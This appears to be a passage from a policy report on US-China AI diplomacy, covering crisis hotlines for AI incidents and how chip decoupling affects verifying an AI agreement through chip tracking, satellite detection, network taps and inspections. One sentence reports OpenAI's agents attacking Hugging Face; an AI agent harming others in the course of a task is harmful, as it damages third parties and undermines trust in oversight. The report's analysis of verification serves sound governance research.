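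The drawback is that the two governments cannot trade concessions on chips for concessions on safety. China could not, for example, offer stricter testing of its most capable models in return for more processors. If Beijing came to see the dialogue as a way for Washington to look responsible while holding China back, it might lose interest. So far it has kept attending. Three days after the September summit, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

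These explanations are compatible. Leaders and Taiwan best explain when channels open and close. The trade consultations explain where the AI talks take place this year, and the narrow agenda helps explain why a new chip rule did not stop them. On this evidence, chip controls have not closed official channels, but they have probably narrowed what officials can usefully discuss through them.

### What an incident channel needs

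An incident channel can work between governments that do not trust each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted by Lim and Kok, said it requires them only to acknowledge some shared vulnerabilities. He listed named points of contact, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. These would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

Hotline contacts need the authority to reply as well as a phone line. An officer on night duty in Beijing who must wait for a decision from the party leadership cannot answer a warning right away. The two governments could agree in advance on a few replies that duty officers may always give, such as confirming that they have received the message and saying that they are investigating and when they will call back.

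The two sides also need a threshold for reporting incidents. If it is too low, they will send each other so many notices about minor faults that staff will stop reading them carefully, but if it is too high, officials will spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether to call. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give.

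Regular use of a hotline matters because people hesitate to pick up an unfamiliar phone. In *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis occurs. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour. From 1988 the two countries also ran centres that exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so staff on each side dealt with each other even when there was no crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks Washington and Beijing could easily set up an AI channel and that the real question is whether they will use it effectively.

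AI makes fast communication in a crisis more important. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that communication between the two sides, and the hours leaders had to decide, helped keep Cold War proxy conflicts from becoming wars between great powers. They worry that autonomous systems will shorten that time. A 12-hour delay, as in 2001, would be far more dangerous if AI agents were spreading through a rival's computer networks.

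A quick call also has to be believable. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents attacks Chinese power companies, and Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. Washington calls to say it was an accident, which it would certainly do if that were true, but might also do after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. The call should then lower Beijing's estimate only to 44 per cent. If Washington also sends technical records that it could fake convincingly after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate falls to 9 per cent.

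The records needed to explain an AI incident would belong to a company. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the American government could not have explained what had happened without information from OpenAI. The Chinese government would likewise need information from Moonshot to explain an incident involving Moonshot's models. Each government therefore needs companies to report incidents within hours, through established contacts, and to hand over evidence that another country can examine without learning how to copy the model.

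Companies may delay reporting incidents to avoid alarming investors or inviting lawsuits. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The two governments' September texts do not mention companies in their passages on the incident channel.

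## Checking an AI agreement when the two sides use separate chips

An incident channel requires one government to believe another's account of a single event. A limit on AI development would require much more, because each government would need continuing evidence about buildings it does not control. The United States and China have not agreed to any such limit. If they ever want one, decoupling will affect how well each can verify that the other is keeping to it, because several verification proposals depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are.

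### What an agreement could limit

The simplest rule to write down is a cap on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which set such a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The number of operations is only a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used it because they thought AI safety was too poorly understood for inspectors to judge a developer's case that a model was safe.

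An agreement could also require developers to test models before release, stop work on a model whose risks they cannot manage, or keep weapons data out of training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking any of these rules starts with establishing which models, data and code the other side's computers used.

An inspector has to answer four questions: whether a data centre did the work its owner declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the data centre also did work its owner left out, and whether the country has other data centres that nobody declared. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. It would build a hidden data centre if inspectors had only a 20 per cent chance of finding one but a 90 per cent chance of catching it on each of the other three questions.

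*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. It expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years. The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is therefore among the hardest kinds to check.

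### Following chips from the factory

To count chips, an inspector would record each one as it left the factory, follow it through packaging and testing to a declared data centre, and later check that a random sample was still there. Each chip needs an identity that nobody can copy. A secret key inside the chip could provide one, but Harack and colleagues also mention a cheaper method, in which the inspector sticks glitter to the chip and photographs the random pattern.

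This method depends more than any other on a common supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would work today because so few companies make advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced lithography machines. As a last resort, governments could halt production at these sites. Public research has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

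Investigators can also compare the trade records of the importing and exporting countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But a Huawei processor shipped from a factory in Shanghai to a data centre in Inner Mongolia never crosses a border, so it doesn't appear in any foreign country's customs figures.

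In China, too, only a few factories can make advanced processors, so an agreement could put inspectors at SMIC as well as TSMC. But Beijing would have to let them in, whereas Washington can already learn a great deal about TSMC's output from a friendly government and a company that wants American customers. Decoupling therefore makes counting chips depend more on China's consent.

### Finding hidden data centres

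Satellite monitoring requires neither the other side's consent nor a shared chip supply chain. Analysts can often recognise a large data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment, because AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or water chillers that are unusually large for the size of the building. Smaller sites are harder to recognise, because the coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

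Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records have a similar limit, and inspectors would need the other country's power companies to share them. Huawei's processors use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so a hidden Chinese site of a given computing power might be slightly easier to spot.

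The cap determines whether that is good enough. Assume an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that rate.

| Cap on a training run | Time for 1,000 hidden chips to reach it | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years |

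A cap of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly safe from small undetected sites, but a site that satellites would probably miss could break a cap of 10²⁴ in a month. Better training methods let developers do more with the same number of operations, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. Both estimates assume that nobody deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site with as many as 100,000 chips, though they think concealing one would be difficult.

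### Inspectors inside the building

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, compare its chips and cables with the owner's list, and open some of the servers. This works equally well with American and Chinese chips. Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If one per cent of the chips in a large data centre differ from the owner's list, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

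Inspections can also expose secrets, which is one reason governments resist them. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this risk, because someone walking through a data centre sees little beyond the layout and equipment they came to check. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors don't see those too.

Like satellite pictures, a count of the chips does not show what they are computing.

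### Devices that record what chips do

The most direct way to check what a chip has been used for is to have the chip record it. Secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, and approved software could make the chip sign a statement of each job it has done. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed secret data into a program that both have read, and see only the result. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the model's weights. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of Confidential Computing.

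This method requires the inspector to trust whoever made the chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among its severe problems, especially between the United States and China. They also cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

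They and Baker's group therefore see advantages in separate devices attached to the data centre. Power meters could show whether chips are working harder than the declared jobs require. Network taps could record the data that passes between machines. These devices can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could design together and manufacture under joint supervision. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them with as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside AI chips.

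*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for a tap that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data behind them. The inspector receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator must then send the original data for those hashes to a secure facility, where computers check whether the data match the hashes and repeat the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a misreported record.

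The design contains no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspector, so the tap cannot secretly pass on the model. The design is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of a forbidden training run out through the cables, though it would not stop the run inside the data centre. It also needs guards or cameras to ensure nobody adds another cable. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

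The one real problem with separate chips is that they make it harder for an inspector to check work by repeating it. To repeat work done on Huawei processors, the inspector needs either Huawei processors, which might contain a hidden way to fake the result, or a version of the program that runs on other chips. Different chips round numbers differently, so the results may match only approximately, which leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest using both kinds of chip and comparing the results. An inspector could also imitate the foreign chip in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation, which makes it practical only for very small checks.

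### People who might talk

Interviews and whistleblowers can help reveal violations no matter who made the chips, because it is hard to keep a secret among many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Under an agreement, inspectors could regularly meet such employees in private and offer rewards for reporting violations.

Baker and colleagues consider this one of the quickest methods to set up. Harack and colleagues doubt that it would work when the stakes are high, because a government could give the secret work to a small, loyal group and keep inspectors away from them. Their doubt seems justified for a Chinese military project, where an informer would risk far more than a job. And as AI takes over more research, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

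Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission. Their findings are harder to use in a dispute, because an agency that explains how it learned about a hidden data centre may lose its source.

### How domestic chips widen the estimate

Suppose China has AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, and inspectors know exactly how much of that is imported. Both assumptions are invented. For the domestic part, the example borrows the uncertainty in a published estimate. In April 2026 ChinaTalk put China's stock of domestic AI chips at the equivalent of 904,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 560,000 and 1.1 million. That range runs from 38 per cent below the best estimate to 22 per cent above it.

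| Domestic share of the estimated stock | Imported chips (known) | Domestic chips (best estimate) | Range for the total | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 0 | 2 million | 0 |
| 25 per cent | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 1.81 to 2.11 million | 0.30 million |
| 50 per cent | 1 million | 1 million | 1.62 to 2.22 million | 0.60 million |
| 75 per cent | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.43 to 2.33 million | 0.90 million |
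| 100 per cent | 0 | 2 million | 1.24 to 2.43 million | 1.19 million |

The range widens in proportion to the domestic share. The upper end matters most to an inspector, because it shows how many extra chips might exist. Once domestic chips make up about a fifth of the stock, the possible excess is large enough to fill a data centre the size of Huawei's at Horinger. The uncertainty under an agreement could be greater, because ChinaTalk relied largely on Chinese companies' own sales reports, and a government that meant to cheat could make them underreport.

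Smuggled chips, however, are a larger source of doubt about the chips inside China today than domestic ones. ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips runs from 193,500 to 1.345 million, which is twice as wide as its range for domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similarly wide range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and notes that at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. ChinaTalk's range for legal imports is only 175,000 wide, because the foreign companies that sold them publish accounts.

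Export controls have therefore made chips harder to count, both by encouraging China to make its own and by moving part of the import trade from recorded company sales to smuggling. The effect of smuggling looks larger so far, but that may change if Huawei's output grows as planned.

### The H20 dispute and American location checks

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over possible back doors in the H20 chip. Its statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers to refer to the Chip Security Act, a bill that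 members of Congress had introduced that May.

Neither point is evidence that the H20 had a back door, and Beijing had another reason to discourage purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the dispute shows that a proposal to put trackers in future chips can easily raise suspicion about chips already on sale.

Export controls govern who may buy a chip but not where it ends up, a weakness that supporters of tracking chips want to fix. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business on charges of routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips over mobile networks. Investigators had to reconstruct such shipments from paperwork months or years later.

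The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips, through inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chip itself. In one version of the signal method, a server at a known location sends the chip a question that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of less than 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai, provided nobody had stolen the key. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

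In March 2026, the US chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026, the bill was one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

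In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check a chip's location, its user and what the user does with it. They think the United States could introduce all of these checks in about a year, and say the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial benefit, because the United States might be able to sell China more chips and ban fewer if it could check how Chinese customers used them. That would reverse some of the decoupling.

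Beijing is unlikely to see a device as a neutral way to verify a treaty if Washington has already used it to punish Chinese companies for export violations. Features that can also switch a chip off are worse, because they would let one government disable the other's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A less provocative approach would be to develop treaty devices separately from export enforcement, with Chinese engineers involved from the start.

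### Whether each side can trust its own chips

Separate supply chains could also make verification easier. A Chinese operator has less reason to fear that Washington is spying through a Huawei chip than through an American one, and might accept an inspector's network tap more readily if it were the only foreign device in the building.

The inspector and the operator both need to trust the equipment. An American inspector might believe the records an Nvidia chip produced, but the Chinese operator might worry about what else the chip was sending. With a Huawei chip, the operator would worry less, but the inspector would have little reason to believe the records. Chinese inspectors in the United States would face American chips whatever China used at home. The common supply chain was never neutral, because American companies designed the chips. Losing it therefore does more harm to efforts to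 count chips than to trust in the chips' own records, because that trust was always likely to be weak.

### Arms control between countries that hardly traded

The United States and the Soviet Union verified arms agreements without sharing a supply chain, since each built its own missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed each to inspect the other's bases. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons came with about 500 pages of verification rules.

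Counting Chinese chips would require something close to the permanent monitoring at factory gates used under the 1987 treaty. That precedent is the best reason to think that an agreement could still be possible despite decoupling. Chips would be harder to monitor, though. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed fewer than 3,000 missiles under the treaty, while Huawei alone will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year. The treaty also banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one after the deadline would have proved a violation, whereas an AI agreement would probably leave most chips in use and restrict only how they were used.

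Soviet leaders refused foreign inspectors for decades, then accepted them because they wanted the treaty. China's leaders would face a similar choice about admitting inspectors to SMIC's factories, even with more trade in chips. More trade would mainly make an agreement less dependent on that choice, because there would be fewer chips that only Beijing could count.

The two governments could start testing verification equipment before they agree on any limit. A network tap built from older chips would reveal little about either country's best technology, and engineers from both sides could try to defeat it in a test data centre that held no secrets. The governments would also learn whether they can agree on a device that both are willing to leave running.
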